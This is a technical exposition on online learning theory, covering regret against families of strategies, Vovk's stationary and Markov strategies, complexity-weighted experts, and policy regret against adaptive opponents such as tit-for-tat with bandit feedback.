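Follow the regularised leader is a widely used family of online algorithms. Predictions and outcomes are now vectors, the outcomes have length at most 1, and the loss is their inner product. Let S be the sum of the past outcomes. Moving against S would have reduced past losses, and a penalty λ limits the size of the move. Han and colleagues consider strategies that predict

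w₀ − γ S/‖S‖, with γ = min(‖S‖/λ, 1).

The starting point w₀ has length at most 1. The penalty λ may depend on the round and on ‖S‖, and a rule for choosing λ is called a step-size schedule.

A schedule of penalties can make these strategies much better than fixed vectors, which the penalty in least squares cannot do. In one dimension, suppose the outcomes are 1 for 100 rounds and −1 for the next 100. Every fixed prediction has a total loss of 0. A strategy with w₀ = 0, a small penalty for the first 100 rounds and an unlimited one afterwards predicts −1 from round 2 to round 100 and then 0, so its total loss is −99. With a constant penalty, no such advantage is possible, by the same argument as for least squares.

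Han and colleagues bound the minimax regret for any set of schedules by 4√T plus twice the sequential Rademacher complexity of the functions γ. The forecaster's predictions, like those of the strategies, may have length up to 2. For N schedules the bound is 4√T + 2√(T ln N), which is about 830 for 100 schedules and 10,000 rounds.

Han and colleagues gave no efficient algorithm for this class, but there is a simple one for a finite list of schedules. Because the loss is linear, the forecaster can add two predictions, one from gradient descent, which competes with w₀, and one from exponential weights, which competes with the N moves. The regret is at most √T + √(2T ln N), or about 400 in the same example.

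Infinite sets of schedules are harder, but Han and colleagues show that the regret is still of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if γ changes no faster than its two arguments, ‖S‖/(t − 1) and 1/t. This condition rules out the standard penalty √t. Since γ is 0 when S is 0, the condition requires γ to be at most ‖S‖/(t − 1), but the standard penalty gives γ = ‖S‖/√t. If ‖S‖ = 50 in round 10,000, the standard penalty gives 0.5, while the condition allows only about 0.005.

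For the standard schedules, with penalties c√t and c between 0.01 and 100, a grid of about 930 values of c is enough if each is 1% larger than the last. Rounding c down to the grid changes γ by less than 0.01 in any round, which adds at most 100 to the regret over 10,000 rounds. The combined forecaster has regret of at most about 570 against all schedules in this range.

Later work on tuning optimisation algorithms has a further difficulty, because the gradients an algorithm receives depend on the points it visits. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) presents a method that learns step sizes during a single run of K steps, with regret of order √K, or log K under a stronger curvature condition. This regret measures every alternative by one step from each point the actual run visited, so the guarantee doesn't compare whole runs.

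*A Nonstochastic Control Approach to Optimization* (2023) compares whole runs. Over a sequence of optimisation problems, its method competes with the best gradient method in a class whose members differ in learning rate, momentum and gradient scaling. The loss is not convex in these parameters, so the method learns over a larger, convex class of controllers, much as improper learning does for Luenberger predictors. *MetaGrad* (2021) runs many learning rates at once and combines them. The paper also tests every algorithm with tuning chosen in hindsight for each data set, and describes matching that performance with a theoretical guarantee as a challenge for future methods.

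## How large a family of strategies can be

The regret bounds so far apply to classes with some limit on their size, such as a finite list, a set of coefficients or an infinite family with a small cover. Without any limit, the comparison is hopeless. If the class contains all strategies, some member predicts the best action in every round, and the regret becomes

Σₜ fₜ(pₜ) − Σₜ minₐ fₜ(a),

where fₜ(a) is the loss of action a in round t. Learning theorists call this quantity dynamic regret. For bits and absolute loss the second sum is zero, so the regret is the forecaster's whole loss. Fair coin flips make that loss T/2 on average, and predicting 1/2 in every round keeps it at T/2, so the minimax regret is exactly T/2.

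The minimax regret against all static experts is the same as against all strategies, so reacting to the outcomes gives a comparator no advantage unless something else limits the class.

### Limiting how far predictions move

One possible limit is the path length of the comparator's predictions u₁, …, u_T,

C_T = Σₜ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖.

It is zero for a fixed action and can be of order T if the comparator moves freely. Jadbabaie, Rakhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Online Optimization*, give an algorithm whose regret depends on C_T and on the quality of a hint. Before each round, the forecaster guesses the gradient of the coming loss function, and D_T is the sum of the squared errors of these guesses. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the dynamic regret is at most

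√(D_T + 1) + √((D_T + 1) C_T),

where C_T is the path length of the best actions. The algorithm needs neither quantity in advance. A further bound covers loss functions that change little. If two options take turns at being better by 1/T, for instance, the best action moves in every round but little is at stake.

The same algorithm can compete with a set of strategies if C_T measures how much the best strategy's predictions move. This gives a scale from fixed actions, where C_T = 0, to the class of all strategies. Jadbabaie and colleagues' published definition uses the strategy that leads after each round. That leader can change even among fixed actions, so C_T can be positive for them too. The scale works as intended if C_T is computed from the strategy that is best over the whole game.

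Path length is a poor measure of how complicated a strategy is. On 1,000 alternating bits, the strategy "predict the opposite of the last bit" changes its prediction by 1 in almost every round, so without hints the bound is of order T, which is useless. If the hint is the gradient from two rounds earlier, D_T is only 2 and the bound is about 56, before constants and logarithmic factors, but only because the forecaster built the pattern into the hint.

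### Strategies that ignore the clock

Another restriction lets predictions change freely but limits what they can depend on. Vovk's *Competing with stationary prediction strategies* (2006) considers strategies whose predictions depend on past outcomes and any side information, but not on the round number. Fixed actions, copying the last bit and exponential smoothing are all stationary, but an almanac is not, because its predictions depend on the round number. The game begins with an infinite past, which may consist of blanks, so that a stationary strategy has an input in round 1.

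The class is still too large if strategies only have to ignore the clock. If the past before round 1 is blank, a strategy can count the outcomes since then and look up the next one in a table, so the class still contains a perfect predictor for every sequence. Vovk therefore also requires continuity. For bits, a stationary strategy is continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is some k such that the last k bits determine its prediction to within ε. Exponential smoothing is continuous because old outcomes have little weight. The average of all outcomes since round 1 is not continuous, because earlier bits can change it substantially no matter how many recent bits are known. Every continuous stationary strategy for bits is therefore close to a Markov rule of some finite order, but that order can be arbitrarily large.

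The outcomes themselves need not be stationary. A strategy without a clock can follow a trend by extrapolating from recent values. For example, it can predict

3yₜ₋₁ − 3yₜ₋₂ + yₜ₋₃,

cut off at 0 and 1. If the last three outcomes were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, the prediction is 0.25, which continues the sequence of squares exactly. This rule suits a series that rises faster and faster, although it contains no reference to time.

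Vovk proved that a single forecaster can compete with all continuous stationary strategies in the long run. Predictions, outcomes and side information must come from compact sets, such as closed intervals, and the loss must be continuous and convex in the prediction. Under these conditions, the limit superior of the forecaster's average regret against each such strategy is at most zero on every sequence.

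### Prior weights on a countable list

The construction starts from a countable list of strategies D₁, D₂, … that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous stationary strategy. Each Dₖ receives a prior weight qₖ > 0, and these weights add up to 1. Vovk then applies the Weak Aggregating Algorithm of Yuri Kalnishkan and Michael Vyugin. If Lₖ(t−1) is the total loss of Dₖ before round t, its weight in that round is

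qₖ exp(−Lₖ(t−1)/√t),

and the forecaster predicts the weighted average. This is exponential weights with unequal starting weights and a learning rate of 1/√t, so it needs no knowledge of T. For losses between 0 and 1, the regret against Dₖ is at most

(1 + ln(1/qₖ)) √T.

Vovk's own bound has a larger constant because it also covers negative losses.

The proof follows the logarithm of the total weight, as before, but must allow for a changing learning rate. With η = 1/√t, define

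S(η, t) = −(1/η) ln Σₖ qₖ exp(−η Lₖ(t)).

By convexity and the inequality e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, the forecaster's loss in round t is at most S(η, t) − S(η, t−1) + η/2. Lowering η never lowers S, so changing the rate between rounds can only help the bound. When we add up the rounds, what remains is at most S(1/√T, T) plus the sum of 1/(2√t), which is at most √T. Keeping only the term for Dₖ inside the logarithm shows that S(1/√T, T) ≤ Lₖ(T) + √T ln(1/qₖ). ∎

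To compete with a strategy D that is not on the list, choose some Dₖ whose loss is always within ε of D's. The average regret against D is then at most

ε + (1 + ln(1/qₖ))/√T,

which tends to ε as T grows. Since ε can be as small as we like, the theorem follows.

The result extends beyond compact sets and convex losses. If the forecaster doesn't know how large the outcomes can be, it can guess a range and restart with a wider one whenever an outcome falls outside it. If the outcomes are bounded, it restarts only finitely many times. This version requires very distant predictions to have a very large loss. If the loss is not convex, the theorem can fail for deterministic forecasters, but it holds with probability one if the forecaster and the strategies may randomise.

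When the outcomes are bits and the loss is absolute, the forecaster also matches every finite-state predictor in the long run, because Markov rules of high order do nearly as well as any such predictor, by the inequality of Feder and colleagues. Some of these predictors are not continuous, such as the one that tracks whether the length of the current run of ones is odd or even.

### Why there is no uniform rate

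Infinitely many positive weights that add up to 1 must become arbitrarily small, so ln(1/qₖ) has no upper limit. We can see the effect on bits under absolute loss, where the deterministic Markov rules form a sufficient list. Suppose the rules of order k share a total prior weight of 2^(−k−1) equally. Each of them then has

ln(1/q) = (2^k + k + 1) ln 2.

The table shows how long the game must last before the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 1%.

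| Order k | ln(1/q) | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 142,000 |
| 5 | 26 | 7.5 million |
| 10 | 717 | 5.2 billion |
| 20 | 727,000 | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ |

Better algorithms can shorten these times, but no algorithm can give one finite time for the whole class. In a million fair coin flips, all 50-bit contexts are different with probability above 99.9%. Some rule of order 50 then makes no errors after the first 50 rounds, while every forecaster makes about 500,000 errors on average. The same argument works for longer games with a higher order. Vovk's theorem still holds because the strategy is fixed before the game grows longer.

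### Why the forecaster cannot belong to the class

The Weak Aggregating Algorithm is continuous but not stationary, because its predictions depend on how long the game has lasted and how much each strategy has lost since the start. Vovk uses a diagonal argument to show that no continuous stationary strategy can compete with the whole class. Suppose a continuous stationary strategy D could, and let f be a continuous function that changes every prediction into a different one. Applying f to each of D's predictions gives another continuous stationary strategy, and an opponent can choose outcomes that favour this new strategy over D.

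Vovk's example of a continuous function f that changes every prediction is a rotation of a circle. But the universality theorem for deterministic forecasters assumes that the set of predictions is convex, and a circle is not. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, every continuous f on a compact convex set leaves some prediction unchanged, so the argument needs repair.

For bits and absolute loss, continuity supplies one. Some rule R of finite order k is always within 0.1 of D. Let the opponent choose 1 whenever R predicts less than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. D then loses at least 0.4 in every round. The opponent's choice depends only on the last k bits, so a deterministic rule of order k predicts it perfectly. That rule is in the class, and D's regret against it is at least 0.4T. ∎

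The resulting sequence eventually repeats, since there are only 2^k contexts. Every continuous stationary forecaster therefore fails badly on some periodic sequence. The Weak Aggregating Algorithm avoids this failure because it can keep accumulating evidence for the perfect rule.

### Discontinuous rules

Vovk's *Competing with Markov prediction strategies* extends the method to discontinuous rules. Here, a strategy is "Markov" if its prediction depends only on a signal xₜ that the forecaster sees before round t. This restriction is mild because the signal may include any number of past outcomes.

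For signals between 0 and 1, let φₘ(x) keep only the first m binary digits of x. For every rule D and every m, there is a number of rounds after which

average loss of the forecaster ≤ average loss of D(φₘ(x)) + 2⁻ᵐ

on every sequence. The proof applies the same algorithm to a countable list of rules, each of which depends on finitely many digits. The comparator has to use the rounded signal, but D can otherwise be any function.

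For example, rounding the rule "predict 1 if x is at least 1/3" changes its prediction only for signals just above 1/3, but an opponent who keeps choosing signals there can make the rounded rule much worse than the original. The guarantee has to allow for this, because an opponent who keeps halving an interval can force T/2 errors against the class of all thresholds.

Vovk left open the problem of finding an explicit formula for the number of rounds needed. For predicting bits under absolute loss, the prior weights in the table above give an answer if m-bit signals replace the contexts. With m = 5 and a permitted excess loss of 1/32 per round, about 765,000 rounds are enough. With m = 10 and a permitted excess of 1/1,024, that number rises to about 540 billion.

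### Rates for smaller classes

Under squared loss, a countable list costs much less. With outcomes between −1 and 1, Vovk, in *Metric entropy in competitive on-line prediction*, notes that a suitable weighting has regret of at most 2 ln(1/qₖ) against the kth rule, however long the game lasts. The price of approximating an infinite class then leads to a simple trade-off. If H(ε) is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the smallest cover at distance ε, the regret is at most a constant times the smallest value of

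H(ε) + εT,

apart from smaller terms. The typical rates fall into four groups. The last column of the table is for one variable, smoothness 1 and a million rounds, with natural logarithms and constants ignored.

| Class of rules | Regret of order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many coefficients | log T | 14 |
| Analytic functions of m variables | (log T)^(m+1) | 191 |
| Functions of m variables with smoothness s | T^(m/(m+s)) | 1,000 |
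| Functions of whole curves or images with smoothness s | T/(log T)^(s/m) | 72,000 |

A function is analytic if it equals a power series near every point. Smoothness 1 means that the slope is bounded, and higher values require more derivatives. In the last row, the rule's prediction must also change at most in proportion to the change in the curve or image.

For strategies that look back m rounds, the variables can be the last m outcomes, and the guarantee weakens quickly as m grows. With smoothness 1 and ten past outcomes, T^(10/11) is about 285,000 for a million rounds. The rate for analytic functions of ten variables, (ln T)¹¹, eventually grows more slowly, but it does not fall below T until about 5 × 10¹⁷ rounds.

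These are upper bounds, and other methods improve on them for irregular rules. In *Competing with wild prediction rules*, Vovk considers functions of one variable whose values change by about |dx|^h when the input changes by a small dx. For typical paths of Brownian motion, h is 1/2. For h below 1/2, his bound on the forecaster's regret grows roughly as T^(1−h), compared with T^(1/(1+h)) from covers. With h = 1/4 and a million rounds, the two expressions are about 32,000 and 63,000. His bound also grows with the size of the rule in a suitable norm, so the guarantee is still not uniform over all the rules.

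Choosing a small class may be safer than choosing a large one. Analytic functions can approximate any continuous function on an interval, so a forecaster that competes with them also competes with all continuous functions in the long run. Vovk shows that a forecaster designed for periodic analytic functions has regret of order T^(2/(s+2)) after T rounds against periodic functions with smoothness s. A forecaster designed for that smoothness has a bound of order T^(1/(s+1)). The first rate equals the second with s halved. For s = 2 and a million rounds, the rates are 1,000 and 100. But if the best rule turns out to be analytic, the analytic forecaster's regret is only of order (log T)². Vovk calls this comparison preliminary because it lacks matching lower bounds. Mixing the two forecasters with equal prior weights would add at most 1.4 to the smaller of their total losses.

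### Complexity as a price

Prior weights can also express a preference for simple strategies. *Prediction with Expert Advice by Following the Perturbed Leader for General Weights* (Hutter and Poland, 2004) gives expert i a complexity kᵢ, which corresponds to a prior weight of exp(−kᵢ). The weights must add up to at most 1. One choice is kᵢ = 2 ln(i + 1), which gives the millionth expert a complexity of about 28.

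In each round, their forecaster follows the expert with the smallest value of

Lᵢ(t−1) + √t (kᵢ − Eᵢ),

where Eᵢ is a random draw from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Its expected regret against expert i is at most (kᵢ + 2)√T. Only the losses enter the analysis, so each expert may be an arbitrarily complicated strategy. If the opponent can see the forecaster's earlier choices, the forecaster must draw new noise in every round. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, describe their bounds for countable classes with arbitrary weights as new.

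Another version sets the learning rate from the forecaster's own losses, so its regret depends on the expert's total loss instead of T. If an expert with complexity 26.3, such as one of the Markov rules of order 5 above, never errs, the regret against it is at most about 1,530, no matter how long the game lasts.

For a finite list of N equally weighted experts, regret grows with √(ln N). Here the complexity kᵢ takes the place of ln N but is outside the square root, which makes the regret bound large for complicated experts. Hutter and Poland reduce the bound with a hierarchy. They group the experts by complexity, run a separate forecaster with a suitable learning rate for each group, and combine these forecasters by the same method. For the Markov rules of order 10, this reduces the number of rounds needed to reach an average regret of 1% from 5.2 billion to about 83 million.

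### The cost of computing the predictions

Hutter and Poland point out that the class of all computable predictors is countable, so it fits this scheme in principle. But a list of all programs includes some that never return a prediction, and no algorithm can identify them all. Leshem's primitive-recursive forecasters avoid this problem, but some are far too slow to run.

Covers have a different problem, which is that they can contain too many functions. For functions on an interval of length 1 with slope at most 1, H(ε) is about 1/ε. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the best ε is about 0.01, so the cover contains about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, functions. Vovk describes his results from covers as a first step because he sees no efficient way to run the forecasters.

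A forecaster can average over an infinite class in practice if the weighted average has a short formula. The least-squares forecaster of Vovk, Azoury and Warmuth averages over all linear rules, with Gaussian prior weights on the coefficients θ, and takes no longer than ordinary ridge regression. The Gaussian prior adds a term ‖θ‖² to its regret bound. A cover with more slowly decreasing prior weights would replace this term with one that grows only like log ‖θ‖, but the cover would have too many members to list.

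The forecaster can also take a shortcut for Markov rules of every order by combining one learner per order, as it did for orders 0 to 12, with prior weight 2^(−k−1) on the learner of order k. In round t, every context so far has been new to the learners of order t or more, so they have always predicted 1/2 and a single weight can represent them all. The forecaster then has only t other learners to update, or 10,000 in round 10,000. It still competes with every continuous stationary strategy for bits under absolute loss. It also learns faster, now needing about 17 million rounds to reach an average regret of 1% against rules of order 10. By the coin-flip bound for Markov rules, no forecaster can guarantee this in fewer than about 1.6 million rounds.

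## When outcomes or feedback depend on the forecasts

Strategy regret scores every strategy in the comparison class on the outcomes that occurred. If the forecasts don't affect the outcomes, as with rain, this score is what the forecaster would have lost by following the strategy. But a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers onto other roads, and an opponent in a game responds to earlier moves. The regret bounds still hold in such cases, but they don't show what another strategy would have lost, because it would have faced different outcomes.

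### A prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the forecaster's payoffs in the version from *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026). The forecaster's loss is 1 minus its payoff.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
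| Forecaster defects | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in round 1 and then copying the forecaster's previous move. A forecaster that always defects scores 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 999, for a total of 200.8. Against the opponent's resulting moves, one cooperation followed by 999 defections, "always cooperate" scores 0.6. Defecting scores more than cooperating against either move, so no strategy scores above 200.8 against these moves, and the forecaster has zero regret even against the class of all strategies. But if the forecaster had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the forecaster would have scored 600.

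A forecaster that cooperates throughout has high regret. Against an opponent who cooperates in every round, "always defect" scores 1,000 and the forecaster scores 600, so the regret is 400.

Low regret therefore guarantees a poor result here. Each time the forecaster cooperates, its regret against "always defect" rises by at least 0.2, so a forecaster with regret R cooperates at most 5R times. Each cooperation lowers its payoff in that round by at least 0.2 and raises its payoff in the next round by at most 0.8, so it adds at most 0.6 to the total. The forecaster thus earns at most 200.8 + 3R. Exponential weights over the two actions has expected regret of at most 18.6, so it earns at most about 257 on average.

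### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that includes the opponent's reactions. Write yₜᵃ for the outcome that would have occurred in round t if the forecaster had chosen action a in every round. The two kinds of regret are

Strategy regret = Σₜ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − min over π in Π of Σₜ ℓ(πₜ(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), yₜ)

Policy regret = Σₜ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − min over a of Σₜ ℓ(a, yₜᵃ).

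Strategy regret replaces fixed actions with a richer comparison class. Policy regret keeps the fixed actions but scores each on the history it would have produced. The two changes can be combined by scoring each strategy on its own history. The next table shows the best comparator's payoff under all four combinations of comparison class and history, for the forecaster that earns 200.8 by always defecting against tit-for-tat.

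| Comparison class | Scored on the realised history | Each scored on its own history |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | 200.8 | 600 |
| All strategies | 200.8 | 600.4 |

The strategy that earns 600.4 cooperates until the last round and then defects.

If the outcomes don't depend on the forecasts, policy regret equals ordinary regret against fixed actions. If they do, nobody can calculate policy regret from the record of the game, because the record doesn't show how the opponent would have responded to other forecasts.

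Arora and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by raising its comparators' losses. Suppose that whenever the forecaster plays one particular action, the opponent sets the loss of every action to 1 in the next round. A forecaster that repeats this action loses 1 in almost every round, but its regret stays bounded because every comparator also loses 1 in those rounds.

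*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. It need not when the opponent plays tit-for-tat. In a game of T rounds, steady cooperation earns 0.6T, while a forecaster with ordinary regret R earns at most 0.2T + 0.8 + 3R. The forecaster's policy regret is therefore at least 0.4T − 0.8 − 3R, so at least one of the two regrets must grow in proportion to T.

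### Opponents that never forget

No forecaster can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every opponent. To prove this, Arora and colleagues use an opponent that reacts only to the first action. Let a be an action that the forecaster chooses in round 1 with probability p > 0. If the forecaster chooses a in round 1, every action loses 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action loses 0.

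The forecaster's expected loss is p(T − 1), but it would have lost nothing by repeating any other action from the start. With N actions, at least one has p ≥ 1/N, so the policy regret can be as high as (T − 1)/N. The forecaster's ordinary regret is zero, since all actions always have the same loss. ∎

If the opponent punishes a mistake forever, the forecaster has no chance to learn from it. A useful guarantee must therefore assume a limit on how long the opponent's reactions last.

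### Bounded memory and playing in blocks

An opponent has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat has memory 1. So does a stock market in which an investor's trades don't move prices but switching stocks costs a commission.

Against opponents that remember only the last m rounds, Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ > m, and repeat one action throughout each block. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only that action, so the losses for the rest of the block are the same as if the forecaster had always played it.

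The forecaster treats each block as one round of a shorter game, in which the loss is the block's average. It sees this average only for the action it chose. Learning theorists call this *bandit feedback*, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine just played. A standard algorithm for it is EXP3, by Peter Auer and co-authors, which runs exponential weights on estimated losses. The chosen action's estimate is its observed loss divided by the probability of choosing it, and every other action's estimate is 0. These estimates are correct on average, and the expected regret over J rounds with N actions is at most √(2NJ ln N).

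If an algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, playing it in blocks gives

Policy regret ≤ τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret of the shorter game multiplied by the length of a block. The second accounts for the m rounds at the start of each block in which the opponent's behavior still depends on actions taken before the block, and the third accounts for an incomplete last block. For EXP3, the best τ is of order T^(1/3), which gives a bound of order T^(2/3).

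Against tit-for-tat, 1,000 rounds divide evenly into blocks of ten, and the bound is about 267. The forecaster therefore earns at least 333 on average, while ordinary exponential weights earns at most 257. Over a million rounds, blocks of 110 guarantee about 573,000, close to the 600,000 that steady cooperation earns. By the inequality above, this forecaster's ordinary regret is at least 124,000.

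### Lower bounds of order T^(2/3)

For many opponents with bounded memory, no method can improve on regret of order T^(2/3) by more than logarithmic factors. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) first proves this for bandit feedback when every change of action adds 1 to the loss. The proof uses two actions, one whose loss follows a random walk with standard normal steps and another whose loss is always higher or always lower by T^(−1/3).

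A forecaster that stays with one action sees only a random walk and learns nothing about which action is better. When it switches, the change in its loss reveals the gap plus one random step. Detecting such a small gap takes about T^(2/3) switches, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If the forecaster switches much less often, it can't identify the better action and loses about T^(−1/3) per round, which again adds up to T^(2/3). The proven lower bound on regret is T^(2/3)/40. In a game of a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 and detecting it takes about 10,000 switches, but the proven bound is only 250.

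Seeing the losses of all actions removes this difficulty, but an opponent with memory 2 can restore it. In round t, the opponent gives every action the same loss, equal to what the forecaster's previous action would have incurred in round t − 1 of the game with switching costs. Because all the losses in a round are equal, the forecaster never learns what loss a different previous action would have incurred.

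The resulting rates for policy regret, apart from logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Opponent | All current losses visible | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past actions | √T | √T |
| Charges for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory 1 | between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Memory 2 or more, but bounded | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

The random walk leaves any fixed interval, so these lower bounds do not cover losses between 0 and 1. Ofer Dekel and co-authors proved a lower bound for such losses with switching costs in 2014. The argument relies on dependence between successive losses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if each round's losses are drawn independently from one distribution, a forecaster with bandit feedback can keep its regret, including the cost of its switches, to order √(T log log log T).

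Switching is also less of a problem when a forecaster can move in small steps. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a forecaster in proportion to the distance it moves and lets it see the slope of each convex loss. The forecaster's regret against a fixed comparator is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and a similar bound holds on every interval of rounds simultaneously.

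### Strategies scored on their own histories

Blocks work for fixed actions because the opponent eventually forgets what happened before the block. If the comparators are strategies, blocks can fail even when both sides remember only one round. Suppose the forecaster has been defecting and wants to test tit-for-tat against an opponent who also plays it. Each side copies the other's last defection, so both keep defecting however long the block is, and the forecaster earns 0.2 per round. If the forecaster had played tit-for-tat from the start of the game, it would have earned 0.6 per round.

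Liu and colleagues study this combined form of regret, in which strategies face the reactions that they would have caused. Their comparator may even use a different strategy in each round. They prove that three restrictions are necessary for regret to grow more slowly than T:

- The comparator's strategy must change little in total over the game. Otherwise, the class contains a perfect predictor for every sequence.
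- The comparator must not have perfect recall, for the same reason.
- The opponent must not have perfect recall either. It can preserve its reaction to an early move forever just by copying its own last move, which requires a memory of only one round.

They therefore assume that the influence of the past fades. If two histories agree in their last L rounds, the probability of any action after one history must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, for some γ < 1. Exact tit-for-tat violates this condition because its probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1.

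Under these conditions, an algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T if it has an oracle for non-convex optimisation, but such an oracle may be impossible to implement efficiently. As a practical alternative, Liu and colleagues define a local regret. It is the sum, over all rounds, of the gain from changing the forecaster's strategy in that round alone, including all its effects on later rounds.

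Local regret is a sensible measure against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat. A forecaster that always defects would do 0.2 worse in one round by cooperating, but 0.8 better in the next. A forecaster that always cooperates would do 0.4 better in one round by defecting, but 0.6 worse in the next, so it would gain only by defecting in the last round.

For two players with two actions each, gradient descent achieves an average local regret of order

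4^(m+1) √(P/T) + (5γ)^(m+1),

up to factors that are logarithmic in T or polynomial in m. Here m is the number of past rounds that the algorithm takes into account, and P limits how much the comparator's strategy changes. The theorem requires γ ≤ 1/8, which is a severe restriction. An opponent who copies the forecaster's last move may do so with a probability of at most 8/15, or 53%.

Another of their algorithms controls the full regret and allows tit-for-tat that makes mistakes, say, 5% of the time. It requires all players and the comparator to have bounded memory and to give every action some minimum probability. The opponents' strategies must also change slowly. If the strategies of the opponents and the comparator change by Δ in total, the average regret is at most ε once T reaches order Δ/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For constant Δ, this bounds the total regret by order T^(3/4), up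 to the same factors.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains a rate of √T in a more structured setting, a game of T episodes with H steps each. In every episode, a hidden state changes in response to both players' actions, and each player receives partial information about it. The forecaster chooses a policy for each episode, which selects actions based on its observations and earlier actions in that episode. The opponent's behaviour is a fixed function of the forecaster's last m policies, including the current one. The comparator is the best single policy, scored against the opponent behaviour it would have provoked.

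The theorem's main assumptions are that similar policies provoke similar responses, that a few steps of observations reveal enough about the hidden state, and that the forecaster knows a class of models containing the true one. Policy regret is then of order √(dT), apart from logarithms and factors that depend on H, m and other features of the problem. Here d measures the complexity of the model class. Arora proves a lower bound of order √(dT) even for an opponent that never reacts.

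This rate is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bounds because the proofs of those bounds use losses that drift unpredictably over time. Here the game and the opponent's reaction rule stay the same, so data from one policy can help predict the results of others.

The algorithm keeps each policy for a long stretch of episodes and ignores the first m − 1 episodes of each stretch, while the opponent adjusts. It chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data, and drops it as soon as new data are inconsistent with that model. If it followed a fixed schedule instead, its policy regret would be at least T/4 in some games. The guarantee covers only the amount of data, because finding the best policy is computationally hard even when the forecaster knows the model.

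### When the forecaster sees only its own loss

Bandit feedback makes it harder to compete with strategies even when the outcomes don't react to the forecasts. A strategy takes past outcomes as its input, but the forecaster may have seen only the losses of its own actions. The forecaster can still run a strategy whose next action depends only on what the forecaster has observed.

For such strategies, EXP3's estimates are enough. In each round, every strategy receives the estimated loss of the action that it recommends. With N strategies and A actions,

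Regret ≤ √(2AT ln N).

The proof again tracks the total weight. Since e⁻ˣ ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, the regret is at most (ln N)/η plus η/2 times the expected sum over rounds of the weighted average squared estimate. If the forecaster chooses action a with probability P(a), that action contributes P(a) · P(a) · (loss/P(a))², which is at most 1. Each round therefore contributes at most A, and the best η gives the bound. ∎

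For ten strategies, five actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 480, compared with 107 when the forecaster sees every loss.

*Adaptive Bandits* (Maillard and Munos, 2011) defines such strategies by grouping histories into classes, for example by the last three moves, and assigning one action to each class. It covers both arbitrary opponents and opponents whose rewards depend, with some randomness, only on the class of the history.

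If the forecaster knows the right way to group histories, it can run a separate copy of EXP3 for each class, as it did for contexts. For C classes, the regret is at most √(2ACT ln A). If the forecaster instead has M possible groupings, called models, practical algorithms from Maillard and Munos have regret of order T^(2/3) C^(1/3) √(log M).

The forecaster can achieve a better rate by running exponential weights over every strategy in every model, using the product formula for Markov rules to avoid listing them. Its work per round is proportional to the number of models, and its regret is at most

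√(2AT(C ln A + ln M)).

With two actions, 32 classes, ten models and a million rounds, this is about 9,900, while the earlier expression is about 48,000 even without its constant.

All these bounds use the realised history to evaluate strategies, and Arora and colleagues criticise Maillard and Munos for keeping this standard. By this standard, "always defect" is still the best response to tit-for-tat among rules based on the opponent's last move.

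Learning algorithms are also difficult to use as comparators. An algorithm that learns from its own losses would have tried actions that the forecaster didn't take, so the forecaster cannot work out what the algorithm would have done next.

Suppose learner X loses 1 each of the first 100 times the forecaster follows its advice and nothing after that, while learner Y loses 0.4 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, X would lose 100 if the forecaster always followed it, and Y would lose 4,000. The forecaster chooses between them using exponential weights and sees the loss of both recommendations in every round, but X learns only when the forecaster follows it.

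X falls behind by 0.6 per round, and at the usual learning rate of 0.0235 the forecaster follows it only about 49 times in the game. X therefore never completes its 100 failures, and the forecaster loses about 4,030. The forecaster's ordinary regret is only about 30, because X's recommendations in this game would have lost 1 in every round. As with tit-for-tat, the realised history doesn't show what would have happened if the forecaster had chosen differently from the start.

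If the forecaster followed each learner at least 5% of the time, X would get past its failures within about 2,000 rounds, but the forecaster would also waste rounds on learners that never improve. In 2017, Alekh Agarwal and co-authors proposed a more careful method, Corral. It prevents a learner's probability from falling too quickly, and when that probability becomes very small, it raises the learning rate it uses for that learner, so that the learner can recover if it starts to do well. Corral's guarantee compares the forecaster with each learner run on its own, provided that the learner's regret increases only moderately when it receives feedback less often.
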